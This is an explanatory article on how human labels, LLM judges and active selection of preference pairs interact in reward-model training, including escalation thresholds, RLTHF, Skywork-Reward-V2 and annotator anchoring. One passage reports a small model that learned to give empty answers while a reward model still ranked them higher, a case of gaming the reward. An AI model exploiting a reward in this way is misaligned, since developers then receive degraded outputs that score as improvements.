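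Two items from ChaosNLI show the difference. This dataset, introduced in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020), has 100 crowd labels for each of several thousand items. In most of them, annotators read a sentence and say whether a second sentence is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. In one item, the first sentence describes a person gliding with a huge parachute, and the second says the person "is falling to safety". In the other, the first sentence describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the second says she is listening to music.

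Both items originally had five labels, three for "definitely correct" and two for "neither". With 100 new labels, the parachute item split 50 to 50, while 93 people chose "neither" for the headphones item. The extra labels settled the headphones item, overturning its original majority, but not the parachute item. The majority changed in 25% of the items from one source and 32% of those from another. These rates are high partly because Nie and colleagues chose items from these sources on which only three of the first five annotators had agreed.

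Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tries to estimate the two kinds of uncertainty separately. The judge predicts what share of people would choose each label. A small regression, fitted to the labels already collected, then estimates how many human labels that prediction is worth. If the prediction is worth 5 labels and the item already has 3 real ones, the total evidence is 8 labels. The uncertainty about the next person's label divides into two parts:

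total uncertainty = expected human disagreement + ignorance

The total is the entropy of the current best estimate of the shares, the same measure SCOPE uses. Human disagreement is the average entropy over all the shares still plausible given the evidence, and ignorance is the total minus human disagreement.

Two preference pairs can both have an even split as the best estimate but different amounts of evidence behind it. Suppose the first has no human labels, only a prediction that counts as much as 5 of them, and the second has the same prediction plus 95 human labels. Total uncertainty is 0.69 for both, so a system that escalates on total uncertainty would treat them alike. But ignorance is 0.09 for the first pair and only 0.005 for the second, so another label on the second would be almost useless.

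Lail first tested the method on 500 imaginary three-sided dice, because their true odds are known exactly. The judge, a version of GPT-5.6, read a description of each die that ranged from no information to strong hints, and predicted how 100 rolls would turn out. Each roll stands for a random annotator's label, so a fair die is like a question that divides people evenly. Estimated ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the actual error and 0.08 with the true spread of the rolls. Estimated disagreement had a correlation of 0.45 with the true spread and −0.12 with the error. The method therefore separated ignorance from disagreement, but it had considerable help because the regression used the type of description for each die. Real data usually gives a much less clear sign of how much information the judge has.

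The judge's stated confidence was misleading. It averaged 91 out of 100 when the judge had no information about the die, and 15 when the judge had strong hints and the predictions were almost perfect. Sending a person the dice with the lowest stated confidence was no better than choosing dice at random.

The second test used the 3,113 items in ChaosNLI with three possible labels. Lail revealed between zero and ten human labels for each item and let several rules choose a tenth of the items for further labelling. The estimate improved as new labels came in, and Lail measured the improvement against a separate half of the 100 labels. The error for an item is the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and actual shares, so it runs from 0 to 2. Added up over the 311 chosen items, the reductions were:

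| Rule for choosing items | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Most ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Random | 8.3 |
| Most total uncertainty in the judge's prediction | 8.2 |

Choosing items by estimated ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing them by total uncertainty, which did no better than chance. But picking the items with the fewest labels worked about as well as using the whole model, since the difference between 15.0 and 14.3 is far smaller than the margin of error. In the regression, the judge's predictions were worth about five labels on nearly every item, so the ignorance estimate mostly reflected how many human labels an item already had.

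The 15.0 also did not come from the comparison Lail had planned to rely on, which ranked items by the expected benefit of one more label. That ranking removed 12.7 units, and its advantage over ranking by total uncertainty was within the margin of error. Lail discloses this and calls for data in which the judge's knowledge varies widely between kinds of item.

The experiment offers developers a more modest lesson than the 83% suggests, which is to send new human labels to the items that have few or none. In many projects, none of the escalated items has a human label yet, so counting labels can't help. If the judge's ignorance also varies little between items, ranking by ignorance gives almost the same order as ranking by total uncertainty. The experiment doesn't show how to choose items in that situation.

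Jung and colleagues collected three to five human labels for each of 600 Chatbot Arena pairs. On average, 82% of annotators sided with the majority on pairs where the cascade of automated judges had abstained, compared with 90% on the pairs it had decided. People were thus more divided on the abstained pairs, but less than if they had chosen at random, which would give about 70% to 75% with so few votes. Many of these pairs probably had an answer that most people preferred and the judges couldn't identify, so escalating them makes sense. For pairs that really divide people, low confidence is a good reason not to trust the judge's verdict, but a single expert's choice won't settle the matter, and the developer may do better to record that opinion is split.

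A judge can also flag cases it lacks the information to decide. In the moderation system of Bachar and colleagues, the model can label the evidence inconclusive, for instance because a transcript is missing, or label the case as not defined by the policy. Bachar and colleagues send the first kind to senior reviewers and use the second to improve the policy. A person should check a sample of these flags, because the model assigns them itself and stated confidence performed poorly in Lail's tests.

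### What the guarantees assume about new data

A threshold is only valid for items like those in the calibration set. *Trust or Escalate* assumes that the calibration items and the new ones are drawn independently from the same source. *SCOPE* assumes that they are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. New topics, new kinds of user or a new prompt for the judge can break these assumptions.

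Jung and colleagues tried one such change by calibrating the cascade on answers from some Chatbot Arena models and testing it on answers from others. The cascade still met each target in more than 90% of runs. At an 85% target, coverage was 55%, compared with 63% in the ordinary test. This is reassuring, but the change was fairly mild because all the models came from the same period and the same public site.

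A larger change in the answers can make a threshold unreliable even if users ask the same questions. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) describes how this happens when a new model's style interacts with a bias of the judge. Suppose a judge favors long answers, and the models in the calibration set all wrote answers of similar length. If a new model writes twice as much, the judge will prefer its answers with high confidence, so even wrong verdicts will pass the threshold and won't be escalated to a person. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites recent work in which guarantees for language model outputs failed on shifted data unless someone verified them again.

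Training a model on a judge's verdicts creates such a shift by design, so a threshold set before training may no longer be valid afterwards.

People therefore need to label some of the items that the judge decides confidently, as well as the ones it escalates. A random sample of 100 confident decisions is enough to detect a serious problem. If the true disagreement rate is still 10%, the sample would contain 18 or more disagreements only about 1% of the time, so a team that finds 18 should stop relying on the threshold and recalibrate it with fresh labels. The team should repeat this check whenever it adds a model to the comparison or changes the judge.

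## Which preference pairs are worth a human label?

Escalation gets a person's verdict on the items that an automated judge would probably get wrong. A label for training a reward model, by contrast, is valuable if it improves the model's scores for new answers, even if nobody cares which of the two labelled answers is better. In active learning, software picks the pairs whose labels should improve those scores most.

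### What one comparison is worth

A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, called features, and adds them up with a weight for each to get the score. Liu, Shi and Sun put the length of the list at 4,096 for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. Labels help by narrowing down the weights. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, measure this with Fisher information, a standard statistical quantity. For a single feature and a single label, it is

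information = d² × p(1 − p)

Here d is the difference between the two answers on that feature, and p is the Bradley-Terry probability that a person prefers the first answer. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0475 at p = 0.95, about a fifth as large. If 95% of people would choose the same answer, the developer can guess the label and learns little by paying for it. Shen, Sun and Ton compare this to chess, where one learns little about either player's skill from a game between a world champion and a beginner.

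It would be a mistake to conclude that the best pairs are always those with p = 0.5. Two nearly identical answers also have p = 0.5, but d is close to zero, so the label is worthless. With one feature and a true weight of 1, the two factors pull against each other:

| Difference d | Probability p | p(1 − p) | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.44 |
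| 5 | 99% | 0.007 | 0.17 |

In this simple case, the most informative pair is one on which 92% of people agree. With a hundred labels on such pairs, the standard error of the estimated weight would be about 0.15, compared with 0.23 for pairs with a difference of 1.

When answers vary on several features, two answers can differ a lot and still be a close call. For example, one may be much more accurate and the other much friendlier, so that the two advantages cancel out. A label on that pair helps show how people weigh accuracy against friendliness, which the reward model has to learn. The most informative pairs are therefore close calls between very different answers.

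The pairs in a batch should also differ from one another. The information from all the pairs adds up to a matrix with a row and a column for each feature, and Shen, Sun and Ton choose the batch whose matrix has the largest determinant, which is called D-optimal design. Suppose the only features are accuracy and brevity, and there is money for two labels on pairs with p = 0.5. If both pairs differ by 1 only in accuracy, the determinant is 0.5 × 0 = 0. If one pair differs by 1 only in accuracy and the other by 1 only in brevity, it is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625.

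They tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, with ten answers to each. In every round they drew 500 prompts, which gave 22,500 possible pairs. A selection method picked between 125 and 1,000 of them, and the team retrained a small reward model on all the labels so far. They compared eight methods on answers from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The D-optimal rule, and a variant that takes earlier labels into account, ranked new answers best and varied least between repeated runs. Both did better than picking the pairs closest to p = 0.5 or those with the largest score gap. Small batches with frequent retraining worked best.

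However, existing reward models supplied all the labels, so the experiment left out the main problem with asking people to compare similar answers, which is that they get tired or start guessing.

### Close calls and careless labels

*Fisher information* already accounts for honest disagreement, since p = 0.5 means that half of people would choose each answer, but not for annotators who stop paying attention when a choice is hard.

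Suppose annotators guess at random on a share c of the close calls and consider the rest carefully. At p = 0.5, the first factor then falls from 0.25 to 0.25 × (1 − c)². If they guess on 30% of the close calls, it is about 0.12, still more than twice the 0.0475 of an obvious pair. If they guess on 60%, it is 0.04, and an obvious pair with equal feature differences is worth more, provided that annotators never guess on obvious pairs. Close calls are therefore worth labelling if the annotators are careful, but perhaps not if they are hurried. Repeating some of the close pairs, as described earlier, would help to show which kind of annotator the developer has.

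Researchers disagree about whether near-ties are the best pairs to label. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) treats them as the most informative and reports consistent gains over existing methods, both in the reward model's accuracy and in its choice of the best of several answers. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) argue that people give unreliable answers when two items are nearly identical or so different that they share no basis for comparison. Their model of human choice therefore favors pairs a moderate distance apart. This seems right for extreme cases, such as a limerick against a legal memo, but the best distance depends on the annotators and the task.

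Nobody knows p before collecting labels, so software has to use the current reward model's estimate, and an untrained model may put every pair near 0.5. Some selection methods therefore train several copies of the scoring layer and measure how much their scores differ. If half the copies estimate p at 0.1 and the other half at 0.9, the uncertainty comes from what the model has not yet learned, and a label can reduce it.

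### RLTHF step by step

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, start from a dataset that a language model has already labelled and use people to repair it. The procedure has six steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o in the main experiment, labels every pair according to a short description of the task and the user's criteria.
2. The developer trains a reward model on these labels.
3. For each pair, software subtracts the score of the answer that GPT-4o rejected from the score of the one it chose, and sorts the pairs by this gap. At +4, the reward model firmly agrees with GPT-4o's label, and at −4 it firmly contradicts it.
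4. Software flips the most contradictory labels without asking anyone. To find the cut-off, it looks for the point near the top of the sorted list where the gap stops falling steeply. If that happens at +2, it flips every label with a gap below −2.
5. People label the pairs that come next, starting at −2 and working upwards until they have used up the budget for the round.
6. Software builds a new training set from the human labels, each repeated four times, and the GPT-4o labels with the larger positive gaps. It leaves out a wide band of doubtful pairs at first and a narrower one later. The developer then trains a new reward model and repeats steps 3 to 6.

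Like the earlier checks for labels to which a model gives a low probability, this method works only if most of the labels are right, at least on the easy pairs. The user therefore first checks a small sample from the top of the list, less than 0.1% of the data.

To save more labels, the team ran the procedure on a random quarter of the dataset and had the final reward model label the rest. People labelled 4% of that quarter per round, or 1% of the whole dataset. In total, they labelled 6% of HH-RLHF, about 9,700 of 161,000 pairs, and 7% of TL;DR, the Reddit summaries.

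On held-out pairs, the reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels alone to 89.6% for HH-RLHF, and from 78.8% to 88.0% for TL;DR. Xu and colleagues also trained a small language model on each set of labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare its answers with those of the same model before preference training:

| Source of labels | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
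| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels for every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

They conclude that 6–7% of the human labels are enough to match full human annotation, and that the resulting language models are even better.

### What the RLTHF test measured

The experiment used existing human labels, some of which the team had changed. Before the experiment, the team trained a reward model on all the original labels and reversed every label that differed from the reward model's prediction. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR. When the procedure required a human label, software looked up the revised one. The team also measured accuracy against the revised labels.

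So the "human" standard is largely one reward model's output. It contains few of the mistakes, minority preferences and split votes that make real human labels hard to predict, so another reward model can learn it much more easily. A model that matched the revised HH-RLHF labels perfectly would agree with only 75% of the original ones.

Xu and colleagues say they made the change because errors in the original labels end up among the hard pairs that RLTHF sends to people, and would count against the method unfairly. They also show that training on the revised labels raises the win rate for HH-RLHF from 51.0% to 55.7%, which is a good argument for cleaning training data. But a real project would face the same problem, because it would send annotators the pairs they are most likely to mislabel or disagree on. The team suggests that people would make fewer errors if they had fewer pairs to label.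 This is plausible, and could be tested by paying annotators to label the selected pairs.

On HH-RLHF, the team reports that each human label raised accuracy 15.9 times as much with RLTHF as with random selection. Better selection can't easily explain such a large factor, because GPT-4o was already right on about three quarters of the pairs. A randomly placed human label therefore corrects an error about one time in four. Even if every targeted label corrected an error, targeted labels would correct only about four times as many errors as random ones.

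Much of the rest probably comes from step 6. When the team kept the targeted labels but stopped repeating them and stopped leaving out doubtful pairs, accuracy on HH-RLHF after five rounds was 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method and 75.0% at the start. This version began with labels from the weaker GPT-4o mini. Targeting alone therefore added only 0.8 points. The random baseline, as the team describes it, only mixes human labels into GPT-4o's. A fair test would also repeat the random human labels four times and leave out the doubtful pairs.

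RLTHF shows that software can recover a consistent labeling standard from a small share of the labels. This could help a company with a clear written policy and one or two experts who apply it consistently. The result is weaker evidence about the preferences of a large and varied group of users.

### Large gaps beat uncertainty in ActiveUltraFeedback

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) labels one pair of answers for every prompt, so the choice is which two answers to compare. Thirty open models from 12 families each answer the prompt, and a reward model with several scoring layers predicts each answer's score and how uncertain that score is. A selection rule uses these predictions to pick two of the answers. A model judge then rates both from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the answer with the higher average wins.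 The team updates the reward model after each batch and continues until it has used all the prompts.

To compare the selection rules, the team used each finished dataset for two purposes. They fine-tuned a language model with direct preference optimisation and averaged its scores on four benchmarks, and they trained a new reward model and tested it on RewardBench 2. The gains over the starting model, in percentage points, were:

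| How the rule chooses two answers | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers that are probably good (MaxMinLCB) | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| Large predicted gap, with some randomness (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest gap that is still plausible (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Always a small and a large Qwen model (DeltaQwen) | 13.7 | 10.0 |

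The team disregards differences below 0.8 points for fine-tuned models and below 2 points for reward models. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain comparison was worse than choosing at random for fine-tuning and no better for reward models. Selecting pairs for a large gap in quality beat random selection for both. With this approach, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better fine-tuned models than 60,000 random ones, hence the team's figure of one sixth of the data. The reduction was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection.

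More than half of the fine-tuning advantage of DRTS over random selection comes from AlpacaEval 2, which uses a model judge to compare answers. The DeltaQwen result in the last row of the table is another reason for caution. DeltaQwen needs no labels. It always treats the answer of a model with 32 billion parameters as better than that of one with 0.6 billion. It produced the best fine-tuned model and by far the worst reward model. Direct preference optimisation seems to benefit from a strong contrast between the two answers, whether or not a label adds anything new about preferences. A reward model needs to learn finer distinctions, so varied pairs matter more.

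Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report an even larger saving: their method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match a standard one trained on 200,000. But a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the choices, drawing each one at random with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry formula, so the simulated annotators disagree in exactly the way the theory assumes. The new method also updates the language model after every 64 choices and includes a change that stops training from breaking down, while the standard one collects all its pairs from the original model. The tenfold saving comes from all these changes together, so it doesn't show how much choosing pairs contributes on its own. The team also claims that a million labels could match a billion, but this is an extrapolation.

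### When random selection does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether active selection is worth the effort when a language model learns from its own answers. The researchers trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. Their selection method first picks the prompts for which the model's output is most uncertain. From the answers to these prompts, it then picks the pairs with the largest score gap, using scores derived from the language model itself. Reward models and models from the GPT-5 family supplied the labels.

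The selection method had no consistent advantage over random selection. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge, though many of the differences are within the noise of three runs each. It was ahead in all six combinations with judges from the GPT-5 family. When GPT-5 judged a 7-billion-parameter model on general instructions, the model beat its starting version in 54.7% of comparisons after training on random pairs and 49.0% after training on selected pairs.

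Each round of selection and training also took 20.2 times as long, at 181 seconds instead of 9. Oh and colleagues treat this as a strong argument against the method, which it is when a model supplies the labels cheaply. The argument is weak for human labels. If the GPU costs $4 an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 19 cents, while a single human label costs $1 or more, so the method would more than cover its extra computing cost if it saved even one human label per round.

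Selection helped most clearly in runs that were prone to collapse. In one example, a 2-billion-parameter model learned to give empty answers, and the reward model that judged it still ranked them above the original answers more than 70% of the time. For the same model and judge, accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with random pairs and hardly changed with selected ones. But the results with random pairs varied so much that one failed run out of three could explain the average. Selection also didn't reliably prevent losses, since average accuracy fell by more than 9 points under both methods on general instructions with a different reward model.

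Oh and colleagues point out that they tested only one selection method, on models of up to 7 billion parameters and with two sources of prompts. Larger models may behave differently. Since models supplied all the labels, the experiment can't show how selection works with human annotators.

Few tests use labels from people. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) includes one, using crowd workers' choices between movements in simulated control tasks. None of the active methods beat random selection. None predicted the workers' choices well either, so the result is weak evidence about language models, but it suggests that gains with simulated labels may not carry over to people.

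### Why the results differ

A likely reason *ActiveUltraFeedback* and *Random Is Hard to Beat* got opposite results is that they chose pairs from different pools of answers. *ActiveUltraFeedback* used thirty models of very different sizes, which produce some excellent answers and some terrible ones, so software that can tell them apart will find much stronger contrasts than random selection would. *Random Is Hard to Beat* used several answers from one small model, which are more alike, so there is less to gain from choosing. A general rule about whether to label close or obvious pairs can't explain the difference, because both papers tried to find pairs with a large gap.

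The quality of the scores used to select pairs probably matters too. Melikidze and colleagues used a reward model that learned from the judge's labels as they came in. *Random Is Hard to Beat* instead scored each answer by how far training had changed the model's probability of writing it. At the start of training, every answer has the same score, so differences in score can't help select pairs.

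The RLTHF experiment differs from both because it starts with a full set of labels, about a quarter of them wrong by the experiment's own standard. Finding those errors is easier than predicting which unlabelled pair will be most instructive. A developer who already has model-written labels can therefore expect more from targeted human work than one who starts with none. Skywork-Reward-V2 took another approach and looked for pairs that resemble a reward model's known mistakes.

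None of this shows how much active selection saves when people do the labelling, so a developer should run a small trial before relying on it. For example, annotators could label 1,000 random pairs and 1,000 selected ones, and the developer could train a reward model on each set in the same way, including any repetition of labels. The developer should then test both models on a separate random sample of human-labelled pairs. The selected pairs can't serve as that test because, if most of them are close calls, even an excellent reward model will appear to be wrong nearly half the time.

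## What do human labels add to a mostly automated pipeline?

Most experiments on choosing pairs for labelling use simulated annotators. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, people labelled data for about nine months, and Liu and colleagues also measured how the results changed without human labels. They started with 40 million public preference pairs, used people, language models and reward models to check the labels, and kept 26 million pairs for training. People verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, at most 2% of the final training data.

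### Eight rounds with annotators

Language models first write a short description of each pair. The description covers the kind of task, whether the question has an objective answer, how controversial it is, what a good answer needs, and a guideline for judging that pair. For the question about the South African president, the guideline might be to check the name against a recent source.

Annotators then pick the better answer under a fixed protocol, and their choices become the gold labels. They must check facts with a search engine. They may consult language models but must decide for themselves. If they can't tell which answer is better, the team drops the pair. Annotators also start with objective, uncontroversial questions, so the gold labels probably underrepresent the pairs that people disagree about.

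Each of the eight rounds has three steps:

1. The developers train a reward model on the silver labels and test it on the gold ones.
2. For the gold pairs that the reward model got wrong or was unsure about, software retrieves similar pairs from a pool of unverified data.
3. For each retrieved pair, software looks up similar gold pairs and puts up to eight of them in the prompt as examples. Several language models then judge the pair several times each, and software combines their verdicts into a silver label.

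The number of pairs to retrieve, k, depends on p, the probability that the reward model gives to the answer people preferred:

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

When the reward model picks the right answer in a gold pair, software retrieves 8 × (1 − p) similar pairs, rounded up, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. It retrieves 3 pairs if p is 0.7 and one if p is 0.95. When the model picks the wrong answer, the software retrieves 8. Suppose the model gets 250 of 1,000 gold pairs wrong and gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 in each of the others. The software then retrieves 2,000 pairs for the wrong answers and only 750 for the right ones, so nearly three quarters of the new data resembles pairs the model got wrong.

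Software measures similarity using the prompts and descriptions but not the answers. A mistake about the South African president would therefore tend to bring in other questions about who holds an office, whatever their answers. Over the eight rounds, this stage collected about a million pairs.

### Millions of pairs without annotators

The second stage uses the results of the first to filter the remaining tens of millions of pairs. The team trains a separate "gold" reward model on the human-verified pairs alone. A pair stays in the data if its existing label agrees with this model and with either the best reward model from the first stage or the language models. The language models only need to judge pairs on which the best reward model disagrees with the label, which saves a lot of money. A reward model counts as agreeing even if it gives the labelled answer only a 51% chance.

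The team also tried reversing the labels on the 14 million discarded pairs and adding them back. To see whether these decisions were right, people judged random samples of the pairs that the filter had kept or reversed:

| Reward models used as the filter | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two older Skywork models together | 71% | 60% |
| Best first-stage model | 78% | 79% |
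| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best first-stage model and gold model | 86% | 92% |

The gold model alone does better than the best first-stage model, and adding the first-stage model to it helps only a little. This is good evidence that a limited number of human labels can influence decisions about data that nobody reads. However, the people who checked the samples probably followed the protocol used for the gold labels, so the figures partly measure how well the filter learned one team's standard. Even at 86% agreement, people would disagree with more than 3 million of the 26 million labels.

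### What happened without human guidance

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the pipeline by training reward models on differently curated data and comparing their average benchmark scores. The average rose by 2.3 points when people decided which new pairs to keep, but by only 0.1 points, which could be chance, when language models decided alone. Language models did 0.9 points better when their prompts included similar gold examples. The paper is unclear about whether the 2.3-point gain is over the starting model or the previous version, so the exact size of the human advantage is uncertain.

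These tests cover only the first round, because repeating the whole process for each variant would have taken too long. A longer comparison, on an early version of the data, ran the filter for eight rounds with and without human guidance:

| Curation | Start | After 1 round | After 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Models only | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.2 |
| Models only, with reversed labels added | 70.5 | 71.0 | 74.5 |
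| With human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 79.0 |
| With human guidance, reversed labels added | 73.0 | 77.0 | 83.0 |

The gap between results with and without human guidance widened from 2.5 points after one round to 4.8 after eight, or 8.5 if the reversed labels are included. Reversing the rejected labels added 4 points with human guidance and almost nothing without it. A plausible reason is that many of the labels the models rejected were right when they had no gold examples, so reversing them introduced as many errors as it fixed.

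The version without human guidance still benefited indirectly from human labels. It filtered the same pairs that the full pipeline had collected, and the full pipeline had used errors on gold labels to choose those pairs. A project with no human labels at all might have done worse.

The language models used as judges were also weaker than current ones. Early rounds relied on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the team added stronger models with web search only at the end. Voting together, all the judges averaged 86.0 across seven benchmarks, about the same as the team's standard reward model with 8 billion parameters. They were better on questions with verifiable answers (89.6 against 83.4 on one benchmark) and slightly worse at predicting people's preferences (75.7 against 77.3). Repeating the model-only test with judges like these would probably show a larger gain than 0.1,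 at least on mathematics, code and facts.

### The annotators needed help too

A separate test compared three ways of working. The same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs, and the team trained a reward model with each:

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no new labels | 71.0 | |
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Model-written descriptions and guidelines as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
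| Search engines and language models as well | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The gain of 0.4 points from unaided labelling is within the noise, because the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points. Only the version with search and language models had a clearly larger gain. Unaided people added about as little as unaided models, so the first test doesn't show that people are simply better judges than models.

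The gain from the combination is harder to explain. Annotators may be good at noticing when a model's argument doesn't fit the question. They may also have had better tools than the automated judges, since they could search the web and use strong reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Repeating the test with the same tools for the automated judges would show how much of the 3.2-point gain depends on having a person decide.

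Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each. Over nine months this comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, well below the paper's upper limit of 500,000, at a total cost of $8,000 to $84,000. Because some of the authors labelled without pay, Lambert's estimate of $1 or more per label is probably a safer guide for a company that pays all its annotators.

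The paper also suggests how to spend $50,000, assuming prices of 50 cents for a gold label, 5 cents for a silver one and 1 cent for an automatic check. Its example exceeds that budget, because the 50,000 gold and 500,000 silver labels alone cost $50,000, leaving nothing for the several million automatic checks. The budget would cover 50,000 gold labels ($25,000), 200,000 silver labels ($10,000) and 1.5 million automatic checks ($15,000).

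### Better judgement, or the model's judgement?

Help from models can make annotators less careful, and benchmark averages can hide this. To save time, Liu and colleagues had language models mark the answers to objective questions as correct or incorrect before the annotators saw them. The annotators still read the answers, but people may look less hard for mistakes in an answer that a model has already marked correct. Psychologists call this anchoring, a tendency to stay close to the first suggestion one sees.

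Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured anchoring in an experiment with 410 crowd workers. The workers read excerpts from community conversations in New York about Covid and vaccination, and marked which of 20 themes each excerpt contained. Five people labelled each of the 200 excerpts, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked without help. Other groups saw GPT-4's suggestions as a list, a list that named AI as the source, or highlighted options in the form. Another group saw suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B. The team also repeated part of the experiment with conversations from Boston.

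The majority's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% without suggestions and by 81% to 87% with them, depending on how the form presented the suggestions. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference.

The suggestions also changed the conclusions a reader would draw about the community. Unassisted annotators found four excerpts in which people based their vaccination decisions on data, while those who saw GPT-4's list found 19. A health department that read only the assisted labels would think this motive was nearly five times as common.

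GPT-4's suggestions didn't save time either, although the team had predicted they would. Annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt without the suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, partly because they also had to answer a question about how useful the suggestions were. Annotators who saw the suggestions felt more confident, but did no better on a few simple questions that tested whether they understood the task.

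Schroeder and colleagues then graded the models against the human labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 and Llama 0.44 against the unassisted labels. The same output from each model scored 0.79 against labels from people who had seen that model's suggestions.

The same thing can happen with preference pairs. Suppose a judge agrees with people's independent choices on a share q of the pairs, and annotators who see its verdicts adopt them without further thought on a share a. Then

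measured agreement = a + (1 − a)q

If q is 70% and annotators defer on half of the pairs, the measured agreement is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 85%, even though the judge has not improved. A calibration set labelled this way would hide the judge's errors.

The rise in overlap doesn't prove the assisted labels were worse. Someone who has to keep 20 themes in mind will miss some, and a suggestion can remind them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* has no verified answers, so it can't show which of the suggestions people accepted were useful reminders and which were errors. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on labelling in education research, cites an experiment in which suggestions made people less accurate when the model was wrong. The benefit of assistance therefore depends on how often the model is right and how well people notice when it isn't.

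The gold labels for *Skywork-Reward-V2* have the same problem. When the team relabelled gold pairs in different ways, people working without language models matched the original labels on 81% of objective pairs, while language models combined with human curation matched 87%. On subjective pairs the figures were 76% and 77%, which suggests that the tools mainly help with checking facts. But annotators had used similar tools to make the gold labels, so the comparison favors labels made with tools, even where those labels share the models' mistakes.

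The gain of 3.2 benchmark points is better evidence that assistance helped, because other people made the benchmarks. But not all of the benchmarks are independent of language models. The preferences in RMB, for example, come from GPT-4's ratings, with people checking the quality.

### Ways to limit the influence

One safeguard is to ask annotators for their judgement before showing them the model's. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) does this when labelling speakers' attributes from short texts in several languages. Its annotators sometimes found that the model had identified a clue they had missed, such as a remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian. Developers can use the judgement made after seeing the model's answer to improve the data, and keep the first as an independent label. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which requiring people to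 decide first reduced their over-reliance on AI advice.

Keeping both judgements also makes the effect of the advice easy to measure. If annotators change 60 out of 500 labels, and an expert finds that 40 of the changes correct an error and 20 introduce one, the advice has improved accuracy by 4 percentage points. However, this method won't save much time, because every annotator has to do the whole job before getting any help.

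A cheaper option is to have some annotators label a random sample without assistance, like the control group in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. This measures anchoring but doesn't prevent it. If a judge agrees with 70% of the labels on 200 unassisted pairs and 85% on 200 assisted ones, the 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 8 points, so assistance has almost certainly moved the labels towards the judge. An expert would still have to review some of the differences to find out which labels are better.

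Developers can also show annotators evidence without the verdict. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, which crowd workers rated as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority of the crowd workers was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right on only 60.5%, and people were right on 71.3%. Giving people just those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The team picked the confidence threshold that worked best on these same sentences, so this figure is probably a little too high.

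They then tried ten kinds of assistance on the difficult sentences. People relied too much on the fact-checker when they saw its reasoning, verdict and confidence. Showing them only search results and quoted passages helped when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With this kind of help, combined accuracy reached 91.3%.

This is the strongest evidence for any of the safeguards, because the team could compare the labels with verified answers. But the benefit disappeared as the raters gained practice, and the more leading kinds of assistance became harmful, so a project that runs for months needs to repeat the test. Showing raters evidence such as search results also helps mainly with factual questions, like who is president of South Africa, and can't settle whether they prefer a short answer.

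*Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes a method for labelling historical documents in which people see two conflicting model outputs. The paper argues that this reduces anchoring because there is no single suggestion to accept. That seems reasonable for the cases people see, but when both models make the same mistake, their outputs don't conflict, so a person may never check them.

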